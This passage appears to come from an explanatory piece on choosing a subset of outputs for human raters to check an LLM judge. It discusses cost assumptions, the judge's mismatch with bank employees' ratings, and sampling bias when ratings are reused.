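The published saving of $1,041.67 also depends on expensive raters. In that case, 25 chosen ratings of medical texts replaced 50 random ones. Unell and colleagues assumed five minutes per rating and used the $500 hourly rate from *CancerGUIDE*, where oncologists did much longer tasks. For bank employees at £20 an hour, skipping 25 five-minute ratings would save about £42.

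The method uses the other models in place of people when it chooses a set. If all the models rate long replies highly and the employees don't, a set that represents the models' agreement may be a poor guide to the employees'. Unell and colleagues think this kind of mismatch explains why random choice sometimes did better.

The method estimates how closely the judge matches human raters, not how good the bank's assistant is. The chosen set is not a simple random sample, so the bank should account for how it chose the set before reusing those ratings to correct the judge's average.
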